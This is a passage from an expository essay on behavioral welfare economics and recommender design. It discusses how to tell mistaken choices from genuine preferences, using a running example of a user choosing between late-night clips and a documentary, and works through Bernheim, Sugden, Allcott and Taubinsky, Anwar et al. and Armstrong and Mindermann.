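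The test works better where there is a natural boundary. For present-biased people, Bernheim and Rangel separate decisions made once and for all from decisions made in stages. Many economists hold that only the first kind reflects a single point of view, which is a reason to drop the staged ones. Dropping them removes the awkward result from the last section, where a plan worth 4 on each of three evenings failed to rank above one worth 3.8 on each because a contrived sequence of decisions could lead the person into the worse plan. Without such sequences, the person chooses between the two plans only on the first evening, when they value the better one at 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 and the other at 7.6. By the second evening, the first evening's outcome is fixed and the two plans are no longer both available, so the better plan is unambiguously chosen.

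Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version for a person who divides a fixed sum of wealth over time. Once the staged decisions are left out, the best plan is the one the person ranks first at the first moment. If the first period is short, the extra weight on the present affects only a small part of the plan, so the result is close to the best plan under the long-run criterion, which removes that weight.

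The earliest viewpoint takes priority because people cannot choose what they have already consumed, so their later choices reveal nothing about how they would then trade the past against the future. This reason does not imply that planning ahead is better. In the running example, the afternoon goes the same way whatever the user watches that night, so all three options are still available at eleven. Excluding staged decisions rules out the clip-by-clip viewing under autoplay, but not a single decision at eleven about the whole night, in which the user still prefers the clips to stopping.

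A simplicity test would keep only one-off choices between two options, on the theory that people take in more when a choice is straightforward. However, P* can contain cycles once G leaves out the larger menus. The test also fails to resolve the user's conflict. When the only options are the clips or stopping, the user picks stopping at four and the clips at eleven, and both choices are simple enough for the test to keep. The theory behind the test is also about how well people understand their options, so complexity is no reason to discard a choice that someone fully understood.

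If a person ordinarily chooses x over y and rarely chooses y over x, the preponderance test counts only the ordinary choices. Bernheim and Rangel think economists tacitly rely on this test when they favour a person's earlier plan over the choice made in the moment. When a user is choosing between stopping and watching more clips, the extra weight on the present appears only on the night itself, so the user would choose to stop at far more of the possible decision moments than they would choose to keep watching.

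A choice should not be left out of the welfare standard just because the user chooses differently in most situations. Which choice is in the majority can depend on whether an analyst counts the kinds of situation or how often the user meets each one, since a user may open the app at eleven every night but plan an evening only once a week. Counting kinds of situation is also arbitrary, because an analyst can always split one into several, for instance by treating autoplay with a five-second countdown and autoplay with a ten-second countdown as two conditions. Even an agreed count would not show which choices were good. If someone usually misunderstands their options except when these are laid out in one unusual way, the rare choices are the ones to follow. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite studies in which decisions with no immediate consequences varied with the weather at the time, so a majority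 rule would favour sunny-day choices in Los Angeles and rainy-day choices in Bergen.

### Asking people which choice should count

A user's preference for being bound by what they decide at four rather than at eleven does not settle which choice the analyst should follow. The user has to choose between the two times at four or earlier, so that choice is also made ahead of the reward, and whether to trust such choices is what is in dispute.

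Bernheim and Rangel object more generally that a choice about choices is another choice situation, and adding it to G can only leave P* unchanged or make it coarser. To get a finer ranking, the analyst must also discard the original choice that the choice about choices rejected. That gives the choice about choices more authority than the original, and the only choice-based justification would be a further choice between those two, which would need justifying in turn. This regress has no natural stopping point, and the answers might never settle, since each level could reverse the one below it.

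Such choices can also contain errors. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine offering Norma a dollar for each correct answer on a hundred-question test in either history or biology. She would get 80% right in history and 85% in biology, so, leaving risk aside, biology is worth $5 more to her. But if she believes the figures are 70% and 95%, she will pay up to $25 to switch to biology, which is $20 too much. A user deciding whether to leave autoplay on is making a similar forecast about their own behaviour. If they expect to stop after three clips but usually watch for two hours, they will base the decision on a wrong forecast.

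### Bernheim's definition of a mistake

By 2016 Bernheim had given up some earlier positions and made misunderstanding the basis for excluding choices. He distinguishes direct judgements, which concern outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, which concern things that lead to those outcomes. For example, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, which she prefers to apples, so she takes it. Her judgement about the boxes is indirect and poorly informed. Her taste in fruit is direct, at least if fruit is all she is after, and an analyst who objects to it is only expressing a different taste. Bernheim concludes that people are the best judges of their own well-being when their judgement is direct, or indirect but correctly informed.

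A choice is a mistake, on this account, if two things are true:

1. The person's understanding of the options, or of what they lead to, is inconsistent with the information available to them. Bernheim calls this *characterisation failure*.
2. The menu contains another option that they would choose instead in a situation where they had no such misunderstanding.

The definition requires both a misunderstanding and a reversal, because neither alone shows that a choice was a mistake. Norma might have misunderstood her options and still chosen the fruit she prefers, if she likes pears better than apples. People may also reverse their choices because they weigh things differently in different settings, without being confused in any of them. The definition also avoids a circularity in much of the literature, which defines mistakes as choices that go against someone's true preferences, and true preferences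 as whatever their unmistaken choices reveal.

Regret is a ground for leaving out a choice only if it shows that the user misunderstood the choice when making it. If Norma opens the yellow box and wishes she had taken the apples, she may just be judging differently after the event, but if she says she thought the box held bananas, she has identified an error. Similarly, a user's night of watching clips shouldn't be excluded because the user says "I wish I'd gone to bed", but it can be excluded if the user says "I thought it was half past eleven".

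Bernheim illustrates the method with two investments. One puts $10 into an account that earns 6% a day, compounded for fifteen days, and the other pays $24 in fifteen days. Since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97, they are practically the same asset. Suppose Norman would pay at most $12 for the first and $18 for the second (the prices are invented). If he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds, which the price gap alone would not provide, to exclude his decisions about the first asset and keep those about the second. The asset is then worth $18 to him by his own judgement, and the most he can lose by misjudging the first description is $6. The analyst can reach this result without knowing how Norman misunderstood compound interest.

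A designer could treat clips in the same way, by offering the user at eleven a plain choice between stopping and "clips until one o'clock". Suppose the user chooses to stop, but watches until one when the clips arrive one at a time, and at one guesses that it is midnight. This meets both parts of the definition. If the user knows that it is one o'clock, they have still reversed their choice, but there is no evidence of misunderstanding, so the choice to watch the clips still counts.

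Bernheim applies this demanding standard of proof to a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft. They found that people buy less when shops post prices with sales tax included than when the tax appears only at the till, and they treated the extra purchases as errors. But their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Shoppers may have forgotten it at the shelf, or the posted tax may have made them dwell on handing money to the government. Without evidence for the first explanation, Bernheim thinks, Chetty, Looney and Kroft have asserted a misunderstanding without showing one. Similarly, if a platform turns autoplay off and sees people switch to documentaries, that alone doesn't show that their earlier choices were mistakes.

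### The plan against the moment

Someone can understand everything about the clips and still watch them. Bernheim and Taubinsky model a decision as maximising u(g(x)) over the actions x in X, where g gives the outcome of each action and u is the person's own judgement of outcomes. Anyone who objects to the choice must hold that the person misunderstood X, misunderstood g, failed to pick the maximum, or had the wrong u. The first two are characterisation failures. Bernheim and Taubinsky rule out the last objection because it replaces the person's values with the critic's.

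Weakness of will is supposed to be a failure to choose the option that maximises the user's utility function. But if the user endorses the aim they are acting on at the time, a critic who calls the choice weak-willed is objecting to the utility function itself. Bernheim and Taubinsky accept that evidence could show someone following a procedure that could not maximise anything, though they leave open whether such evidence will prove useful.

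So a present-biased choice made with full understanding stays in G, the set of welfare-relevant choices. Suppose two users each plan at four to watch a documentary at eleven, but watch clips until one instead. The first expected to watch clips for ten minutes and feel fine in the morning. The second remembered the documentary, kept track of the time and knew how they would feel the next day. Only the first user made a mistake, and only if accurate expectations would have changed their choice. For the second user, the plan made at four doesn't automatically override the choice made at eleven. The plan may even be the misinformed choice, because at four the user may not have considered how tired they would be by eleven.

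Bernheim and Taubinsky prefer the phrase "present focus" to "present bias" because "bias" implies that the choice made in the moment is the mistake. The β-δ model doesn't establish this, because it predicts the same behaviour whether the error lies in the moment or in the plan. Bernheim adds that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people on their deathbeds rarely wish they had spent more time at the office. Bernheim and Taubinsky suspect economists who favour the long view of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics want everyone else to be like them.

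The deathbed saying is weak evidence because it relies on regret, which Bernheim elsewhere refuses to treat as decisive. But it does show that the long-term view is not obviously right.

On the other side, Cass Sunstein (2020) argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that outsiders should presume people know what is good for them only to the extent that they are informed and also "sufficiently free of behavioral biases", including present bias. In one of his examples, Susan buys the ordinary version of a car although the hybrid would have saved her a lot of money. Sunstein says she was mistaken if present bias led her to give the later savings too little weight and no other consideration, such as a shortage of cash, explains her choice. On this view, a designer would generally follow the afternoon plan.

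Sunstein also attacks Bernheim's distinction between direct and indirect judgements. Norma wants the apple because it is a good snack, and she wants a good snack because it makes for a good afternoon, which is part of a good life. If we describe her aims abstractly enough, nearly every real choice becomes an indirect judgement, open to correction. Sunstein argues that even her direct judgements might be wrong if they conflict with any reasonable idea of a good life. The presumption in favour of people's own choices can therefore be overturned on welfare grounds, though only with great caution.

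The point about abstraction is sound and widens the range of errors that count. A user who watches clips to relax and ends up more tense has misjudged how to achieve their own goal. But the point does not show that a user who correctly foresees both tonight and tomorrow is making an error by caring more about tonight. Calling that preference a bias assumes the standard in dispute. Those who favour the user's plan over the choice made in the moment need a further premise, such as a theory of what makes a life go well or evidence that the moment distorts people's forecasts. The evidence on addiction supplies such a premise for drugs.

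A designer with no grounds for excluding either of two conflicting choices can keep both and still draw some conclusions about welfare. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe Norma, who is choosing between pizza and salad for lunch. Beforehand she prefers salad and would need an extra 74 cents to accept pizza instead. At lunchtime she prefers pizza and would need an extra 49 cents to accept salad. Neither meal is unambiguously better, and the value she places on salad relative to pizza differs by $1.23 between the two times. But she prefers salad plus 50 cents to pizza at both times, and pizza plus 75 cents to salad at both times, so a policy that switches her meal and compensates her by at least that much makes her better off by either set of preferences.

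The economist Robert Sugden rejects this whole approach and would judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that the alternative has limitations of its own.

### When nearly every choice is suspect

Excluding a choice is easy enough if the person decides well under some other condition. Bernheim describes Norman, who knows little about finance and would save nothing for retirement if left alone. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would get him to save 10% of his income. Both decisions are suspect, because he understands little about finance and the advertisements contain no useful information. After an adviser explains the consequences without recommending anything, he chooses to save 8%, and if the only options are nothing and 10%, he chooses 10%. Judged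 by the choices he makes after this advice, the advertisements therefore make him better off than leaving him alone.

Some people may never be in a condition to choose soundly. Bernheim and Rangel mention young children and people with Alzheimer's disease, other dementias or severe brain injuries. Once their unsound choices are excluded, too few may remain to rank many options. The proposal is to fill the gaps with the choices of people who understand their options and otherwise resemble the person. An analyst would look for people who make the same choices in whatever sound situations both have faced, or who respond to the same outcomes with similar pleasure or distress. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that economists already routinely infer a person's choices from those of similar people, because they seldom observe many choices by any one individual.

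Economists already use a version of this method for ordinary adults, taking doctors' choices as a guide to sensible medical decisions or financial professionals' choices as a guide to sensible investments. This can go wrong if the experts have different tastes from everyone else or misunderstandings of their own. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest, for example, that medical training might encourage hypochondria.

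Differences in taste are a serious problem when adults' choices are used to judge what is good for a child. An adult who understands exactly how an evening of cartoons will turn out may still choose a cookery programme, and that is no guide to what a seven-year-old should watch. For someone who has paralysing anxiety attacks, a calm person's choices would be a similarly poor proxy, because a calm person doesn't feel the distress. Bernheim and Rangel would instead study how people with sound judgement choose given what they feel, and then predict what such a person would choose if they felt the same distress. For a child, the analyst would learn how competent adults trade enjoyment now against tiredness later, and apply that trade-off to the child's own enjoyment and tiredness. Adults make that trade differently at four in the afternoon and at eleven at night, so the analyst would still have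 to decide which adults' choices to use.

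## Estimating preferences from a model of the bias

When a user's choices conflict and nobody can show that either choice rested on a misunderstanding, P* leaves the options unranked. An analyst can try to rank them anyway using a more ambitious approach, which Bernheim calls *behavioural revealed preference*. The analyst assumes that the user has coherent preferences, specifies how a bias turns those preferences into choices, and then infers the preferences from the choices.

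Bernheim and Taubinsky illustrate this approach with a model by Kőszegi and Rabin of people betting on a fair coin. In an example with invented numbers, a gambler sees three heads in a row and thinks tails is more likely next. The gambler will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar on tails, but only 40 cents for one that wins a dollar on heads. If the gambler is indifferent to risk, these prices imply a belief that tails has a 60% chance. The analyst replaces the 60% with the true 50% and concludes that each ticket is worth 50 cents to the gambler.

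That correction is easy to accept because everyone agrees about the coin. Bernheim points out that for most choices, the analyst has to take a position on harder questions: what people care about, whether they have one set of preferences or several, and how those preferences lead to choices.

The method can fail even at identifying what people care about. In a model by Gul and Pesendorfer, people care about the menu as well as the item they pick from it, so a user who resists the clips may still be worse off for having seen them. Choices may not reveal such a preference. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe Norma, who always splits a prize equally with her friend because she would feel guilty leaving her friend with nothing. She secretly wishes somebody would take the decision away and give her the whole prize. But if she could choose to hand the decision to such a person, she would feel responsible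 for the result, so she would split the prize instead.

### The long-run criterion

The best-known application is to present bias. In the earlier example, the user at eleven valued each option at that night's payoff plus β times the next day's. Suppose an analyst doesn't know the payoffs or β, but can offer the user small treats of known value. At eleven, a treat worth 0.5 that night or one worth 1 the next day would be just enough to get the user to swap the clips for the documentary. The user therefore values the two treats equally at eleven, so β is 0.5.

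At four in the afternoon, the user would accept the clips instead of the documentary only if they came with a treat worth 5. Let *a* be the extra pleasure the clips give tonight, and *b* the extra benefit the documentary gives tomorrow. The afternoon offer implies that *b* − *a* = 5, and the night offer implies that *a* − 0.5*b* = 0.5. So *a* = 6 and *b* = 11, which matches the payoffs in the earlier table. Similar offers would give the figures for stopping.

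The long-run criterion then removes the bias by setting β to 1, which gives the documentary a score of 7, stopping 5 and the clips 2. It therefore ranks stopping above the clips, whereas P* does not rank the two.

The extra ranking depends on the assumption that β is entirely bias, and estimating β does not test that assumption. Bernheim notes that the criterion amounts to trusting choices made at the earliest possible date with full commitment. An analyst who instead trusted the choice made at eleven could accept every number above and still rank the clips first, because they score 6 at that hour.

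In a model from Bernheim, people pick the option with the highest *s* among those whose *u* clears some threshold. One interpretation is that *u* measures how good an option is and *s* how noticeable it is, so people settle for the most noticeable option that is good enough. A second swaps the two meanings, so people pick the best of the options they notice. A third treats *u* and *s* as preferences that pull against each other. All three interpretations predict exactly the same choices but imply different things about what is good for the person, so choices alone can't show which is right. Surveys of well-being might not show it either, because better options also tend to be more noticeable.

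### Informed people as the benchmark

An analyst can avoid modelling the bias in detail by finding a setting where people choose without it. Chetty (2015), in *Behavioral Economics and Public Policy*, distinguishes *decision utility*, which people maximise when they choose, from *experienced utility*, their actual well-being. The paper lists three ways to identify experienced utility without imposing a policymaker's views: asking people how happy they are, modelling how the two utilities differ, and observing choices in a setting where people are known to choose well.

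Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, used the last of these to study light bulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb saves about $5 a year compared with an incandescent one, yet in 2010 Americans had fitted them in only 28% of the sockets that could take them. Buyers might dislike the light or not realise how much they could save.

In the model, a shopper's true extra value for the efficient bulb is *v*, but bias makes it seem smaller by *b*. The shopper buys the bulb if *v* − *b* exceeds *p*, its extra price. The *average marginal bias* at a given price is the mean of *b* among shoppers who are indifferent between the bulbs at that price. If there are no other distortions, the best subsidy equals the average marginal bias, because a subsidy changes the choices of shoppers who are nearly indifferent. The formula works whether the bias comes from ignorance,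 inattention or something else.

The experiment had 1,533 participants from a panel designed to represent the United States. They chose between packages of the two bulbs at a series of relative prices, with real money at stake. Allcott and Taubinsky then gave a randomly selected group information about running costs and bulb lifetimes, and all participants chose again. Because each person chose twice, the researchers could measure how much the information changed the choices of people with different initial valuations.

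At market prices, the information raised the efficient bulb's share by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the average premium people would pay for that bulb over the incandescent by $2.30, from $2.90. In this model, ignorance and inattention justified a moderate subsidy of about $3. They did not justify a ban, because many people still wanted incandescents after reading the information, and a ban would have harmed them more than it helped the others.

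These conclusions depend on the assumption that the information was a "pure nudge", meaning that it fully informed everyone, drew their full attention to the costs and had no other effect. Allcott and Taubinsky call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach. In a second experiment, at a home-improvement shop, information had no statistically significant effect, with an upper bound of around 5 percentage points. Shoppers there could already see other information and may have been too distracted to take in more.

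A platform could adapt the first experiment by telling users at 11 p.m. how long their sessions usually last. It would ask them before and after this how much they would need to be paid to stop. Any fall in the amount would measure how far they had misjudged the length of their session, but not their present bias, which can remain in a fully informed user.

A standard A/B test, which compares total viewing between users who see the message and users who don't, would not be enough. Some users may overestimate the harm of staying up and others underestimate it, so correcting both groups could leave total viewing unchanged. Allcott and Taubinsky found that an estimate based on total market shares was about half the average marginal bias at market prices.

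### People whose choice does not change with the frame

Often no setting is plainly free of bias. Nobody knows, for instance, whether people choose better with autoplay on or off. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, look instead for people who would choose the same option in either setting. Like Salant and Rubinstein, they call an ancillary condition a "frame", and they make four assumptions:

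1. The frame may affect what people choose, but it does not affect what they prefer.
2. The frame a person faces is unrelated to how they would choose, as when a platform assigns frames at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

In their example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising. Under an opt-in policy 40% of customers allow it, and under an opt-out policy 65% do. The 40% gave permission although refusing was the default, so by the fourth assumption they would also have given it under the other policy. Likewise, the 35% who opted out would have refused under either policy. These two groups make up 75% of customers, and 40/75 of them, or 53%, prefer to share their data. The other 25% follow the default, so the share of all customers who prefer sharing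 could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

The method works even if the company sees each customer choose only once, whereas P* requires knowing how the same person would choose in several situations. But to narrow the range, the analyst has to guess the preferences of people who follow the default. One way is to adjust for observable differences between them and everyone else. Another is to find something, such as time pressure, that changes how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. Assuming that the two groups have the same preferences would be risky, because Goldin and Reck found a strong positive relationship in workplace pension data between employees' sensitivity to the default and their preference for joining the plan.

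The third assumption can fail on a video platform. Suppose the platform randomly switches autoplay on or off at night. The user in the running example picks the clips over stopping under either setting, so the method records a preference for the clips. If the platform also varied the hour of the decision, then in the afternoon the same user would choose stopping and would no longer count as consistent. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that the assumption fails when a bias leads people to make the same mistake under every frame observed. A platform that experiments only at night will therefore mistake any bias caused by the late hour for a preference.

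### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build a recommender on this approach. For each user, an item has an *enrichment* value, u, which is what the user genuinely wants to get from it, and a *temptation* value, v, which is its immediate pull. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment means long-term benefit, stated preference or something else. Their model draws on a two-system model by Kleinberg and colleagues, but describes which items people pick rather than how long they stay.

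Two scores govern what the user does:

choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

rating score = r × u + (1 − r) × v

Here c and r are weights between 0 and 1. The user picks the option with the highest choice score, then gives it a rating that rises with its rating score. The main assumption is that r is larger than c for every user, on the grounds that people reflect more when they rate an item than when they pick one.

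In each round the user can also take one *outside option*, an activity off the platform that the platform cannot predict exactly. The table applies the model to the running example, with c = 0.25 and r = 0.75. The enrichment figures for the first three options are their long-run scores from above, and the other numbers are invented.

| Option | Enrichment (u) | Temptation (v) | Choice score | Rating score |
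|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Clips | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Outside: stopping for the night | 5 | 1 | 2 | |
| Outside: another app's feed | 1 | 9 | 7 | |

If the platform shows both items, the user picks the clips but would rate the documentary higher. A recommender trained on clicks would promote the clips, and one trained on ratings would promote the documentary. If the platform knows the weights and both scores, it can solve the two equations for enrichment:

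u = [(1 − c) × rating score − (1 − r) × choice score] ÷ (r − c)

With these weights, that equals 1.5 times the rating score minus 0.5 times the choice score, which gives 9 − 2 = 7 for the documentary and 6 − 4 = 2 for the clips.

The platform should maximise the enrichment the user actually gets, on or off the platform. Recommending the most enriching item does not always achieve this, because the user may not pick it. One of the three authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* by post, returned it unwatched four months later and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight with little else to do.

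Suppose that on half of all nights the user's outside option is stopping, and on the rest it is the other app. If the platform shows only the documentary, the user watches it on nights when the alternative is stopping and gets 7. On the other nights they open the other app and get 1, so the average is 4. If the platform shows only the clips, the user always watches them and gets 2. Showing both also yields 2, because the user chooses the clips, so an additional recommendation can make the user worse off.

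The best policy changes if the other app is the alternative on nine nights out of ten. The documentary is then worth 1.6 on average (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1), so the platform should show the clips. They are not very enriching, but they are better than what the user would otherwise do. When the usual alternative, such as revising for an exam, is worth more than anything on the platform, the platform should recommend something dull or nothing at all.

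Anwar and colleagues prove that a "locally greedy" policy, which recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round, is optimal over many rounds. Since the user always picks the item with the highest choice score, a list has the same effect as its highest-scoring item alone, so the platform only has to choose one item per round. If an optimal plan starts with a different item and follows the greedy order afterwards, moving that item to its place in the greedy order either leaves the user with the same items at the same probabilities or replaces a chance at that item with a chance at a better one. The greedy plan is therefore at least as good, and the argument extends by induction to any number of rounds.

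The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option will be available. In practice, the platform has to estimate u, v, c and r by finding the values that best reproduce past choices and ratings. It also assumes that the choice scores of outside options are normally distributed, and surveys users to learn how enriching those options are on average.

Another assumption is that an outside option's enrichment is independent of its choice score. This is false in the example, where the other app is both more attractive and less enriching than stopping. On nights when the user rejects the documentary, the platform would estimate their enrichment at 3, the average of the outside options, when it is actually 1. Since the two alternatives are equally likely, it would value showing the documentary at 5 instead of the true 4.

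### How well the model has been tested

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options. Users typically put a weight of about 0.25 on enrichment when choosing and 0.75 when rating. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm recommended fifteen items a round for another 50 rounds. The new policy gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks did, whether it was given the users' true values or had to estimate them.

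Ranking by clicks or temptation beat ranking by ratings or enrichment when the platform's items were more enriching than the outside options, because it kept users away from worse alternatives. When the platform's items were more tempting but less enriching than the outside options, ranking by clicks or ratings mostly drew users away from better alternatives.

The second test used MovieLens, a public dataset of 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. The dataset doesn't record what people were shown or what they picked from it, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed both. They treated each of 25 sampled ratings per user as a film the user had chosen, and used a ratings-based recommender to generate the list it might have come from. If the film was outside their sample, they counted it as an outside option. They set r to 1, assuming that temptation has no effect on MovieLens ratings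 because the site exists mainly to collect ratings. They fitted the model, treated the results as the truth about these users and simulated 50 rounds. The new policy again beat the ratings-based and click-based recommenders.

Both tests show that the policy helps users who behave as the model assumes, but not whether real users behave that way. In the MovieLens test, the temptation values come from lists that the users never saw. As Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, the model also suits services where people pick from a page of titles better than it suits feeds where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it. A run of clips on autoplay is closer to such a feed.

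If temptation affects ratings as much as choices, r equals c and the method fails. The documentary would get a rating score of 4 and the clips 8, the same as their choice scores. The platform would then have one equation for two unknowns, and more ratings would not help. If it assumed that r was 1, as in the MovieLens test, it would estimate the clips' enrichment at 8 and the documentary's at 4. The method is also unreliable when r and c differ only slightly. With c at 0.25 and r at 0.30, an error of 0.1 in the rating score changes the estimate of enrichment by 1.5.

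The weight r probably depends on when the platform asks. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, one executive wants to interrupt users occasionally to ask whether they are doing what they most want to. Another wants users to look back over a timeline of their activities and rate how well each fits their ideal self. A user might rate the clips highly while enjoying them at half past eleven, but poorly the next morning. An engineer who treats either rating as free from temptation is choosing which of the user's states of mind to trust.

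### One record of behaviour, many possible preferences

The assumption that r is larger than c keeps the equations solvable, but it also determines which item ranks first. Suppose the documentary has an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7, the clips have 10 and 2, and the weights are swapped so that c is 0.75 and r is 0.25. The choice scores are still 4 and 8, and the rating scores are still 6 and 4. In this version, the user values the clips more, and the documentary gets good ratings because the user is tempted to look like someone who enjoys documentaries. In this example, the documentary ranks first whenever r is above c and the clips rank first whenever r is below c, so the ranking depends on an assumption about reflection that cannot be tested with the data.

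Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A planner and a reward function together fit the person's behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given the reward function. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants. This is true even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so a longer log of their choices would not help.

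One might hope to rule out the strange pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that this doesn't help. Among the simplest explanations of a user who watches clips until one o'clock are these:

- The user has no preferences and just behaves this way.
- The user values exactly what they do at each moment and is perfectly rational.
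- The user hates exactly what they do at each moment and always picks the worst option.

The second of these accounts is close to what a platform assumes when it optimises for engagement. A plausible account, with ordinary tastes and ordinary biases, is probably more complex than any of them, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each setting. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it. They do prove that reversing both the reward function and the planner in any account produces another that fits equally well and is about as complex. Their results require only a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

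They conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" (beliefs about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational) and cannot get them from observation alone. People routinely agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Bernheim suggests a rule that would exclude the most perverse accounts. An economist might say that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it but orders other things out of habit. If Norman would not order salad under any conditions, Bernheim sees no reason to believe in the preference. A designer who adopted this rule could reject the account in which the user hates everything they pick. The rule doesn't settle whether the user prefers the documentary or the clips, because the user sometimes picks each of them over the other.

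Chetty argues that a policymaker can sometimes act without knowing which model is right. A nudge may help biased people without changing the behaviour of unbiased people. A pause of a few seconds before the next clip might be such a nudge, since someone who really wants the clip will wait. The argument is weaker for a ranking algorithm, because any order puts some items where fewer people will see them.

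### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to the whole project of recovering preferences in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). Their case has four premises:

1. Behavioural welfare economists treat choices that vary with irrelevant conditions as errors.
2. To call a choice an error, they compare it with what the person would have chosen with full information, attention, reasoning ability and self-control.
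3. This comparison gives a definite answer only if the person would then have coherent preferences that no longer varied with those conditions.
4. Nobody has shown that people have such preferences. Psychological explanations of why choices vary need not start with coherent preferences that something then distorts.

They conclude that these economists have no evidence for their picture of a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Even if the customer becomes perfectly informed and logical, they may still want cake more when it is in front of them. The customer has no false belief and has made no mistake in reasoning, so better reasoning need not reveal a single true preference between cake and fruit.

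This objection has little force against the light-bulb experiment, which corrects a belief about running costs and then lets people choose. It does undermine the long-run criterion, because counting self-control as part of good reasoning favours the afternoon plan from the start. Goldin and Reck's method assigns a preferred option to every customer, including the 25% who follow the default and may have no settled view about their data. Estimating one enrichment figure per item similarly assumes that each user has a stable ranking underlying their choices.

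Bernheim accepts much of the fourth premise, since he too doubts that "true preferences" exist in people's heads before they have to choose. But he replies that welfare economics doesn't need the inner agent. An analyst can use "preferences" as shorthand for the judgements people make when they choose, and Bernheim defines a mistake in terms of a misunderstanding rather than a hidden ranking. On his view, if the cafeteria customer knows what both desserts are like, both choices would be valid and neither dessert would rank above the other.

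This reply works for P*, which doesn't require coherent preferences, but not for methods that need a single number for each option. A platform would need such a method to sort 500 candidates by enrichment.

### Valuing opportunity instead

In his own proposal, set out most fully in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden values opportunity rather than ranking options by how good they are for the person. If one set of options contains everything in another and something more, the larger set is better, because people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if they want different things at different times. Sugden addresses people looking for terms they could all accept, rather than a planner who has to decide what is good for them.

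On this view, only the user's ability to choose otherwise matters, so nobody has to decide which of the user's choices are welfare-relevant. The user exercised an opportunity both by adding the documentary to a watchlist at four and by playing the clips at eleven, and the platform did well to allow both.

Sugden's criterion supports letting a platform's users choose how it ranks items and switch at any time. The options might include rankings based on engagement, ratings, date or the user's own watchlist, or a ranking written by another company. Anwar and colleagues also suggest offering users a choice between their recommender and an engagement-based one. They predict that users would always pick theirs, because the part of a person with long-term goals makes that choice. Sugden's criterion would support the offer whatever users picked, and would also support letting them switch back to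 the engagement ranking later.

A strict time limit is harder to judge by this standard because being able to set one gives the user an extra option in the afternoon, but using it removes an option at night.

The enrichment model conflicts directly with Sugden's criterion. In the example, with the two outside options equally likely, the user's average enrichment fell from 4 to 2 when the clips were added to a page that had shown only the documentary. Yet the criterion counts the longer list as better. Someone who accepts the enrichment figures will think the criterion misses a harm, but Sugden could answer that those figures depend on the inner agent he rejects.

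A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as an opportunity when a recommender controls what people notice. The documentary is available on the platform whether it appears at the top of the screen or in position 40,000. If every item in the catalogue counts, almost any ranking gives the user the same opportunities, and the criterion does not rule out one that buries everything except clips. If only the items a user is likely to notice count, each ranking offers a different set. When one screen has ten clips and another has ten documentaries, neither set contains the other, so the criterion gives no way to compare them.

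Letting users choose between ranking rules has the same problem, because they have to notice the menu before they can use it. Many will keep whichever rule the platform sets as the default, and the designer can't use the criterion to choose that default.

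## Clicks, scrolling and watch time

A platform's log records what a user did but seldom the alternatives. To treat an entry as a choice, a designer has to work out which alternatives the user had and whether they noticed them. The designer can then count every choice, exclude mistakes caused by a characterisation failure (the information test), or follow the long-run criterion.

### What the user was choosing between

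A user who clicks a headline could have picked another item on the screen, scrolled on or left. They can see those alternatives, but they know the article only through its headline. If the headline misdescribes the article, the user has chosen an article that was not among the options. Showing an accurate headline to a random group of users would reveal how many would still click.

Some clickbait is accurate. Brown quotes an example from Schuster and Lazar of someone who clicks on headlines about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now but would rather not, because they want to be productive and limit their screen time. If the article shows the celebrity, the user got what they clicked for, so the click passes the information test, but it may still fail the long-run criterion. Brown thinks a recommender can learn that a user would rather not click only by asking them.

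A user who skips a clip after two seconds has compared its opening with a next clip they haven't seen. The skip is therefore better evidence about the opening than about the rest. If the clip is a documentary that starts slowly but that the user would have loved, the skip fails the information test.

People may also skip things they would enjoy to steer the recommender. In the model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a platform that maximises viewing time keeps offering whatever holds people longest. Suppose clips keep the user watching for 120 minutes and a documentary, which they always accept, for 50. The platform gains by switching to documentaries only if the user accepts clips less than about 42% of the time (50/120). The user gives up some enjoyment now with each refusal, so only a user who looks far enough ahead will refuse clips that often. The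 model also implies that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, would greatly reduce how far ahead the user needs to look.

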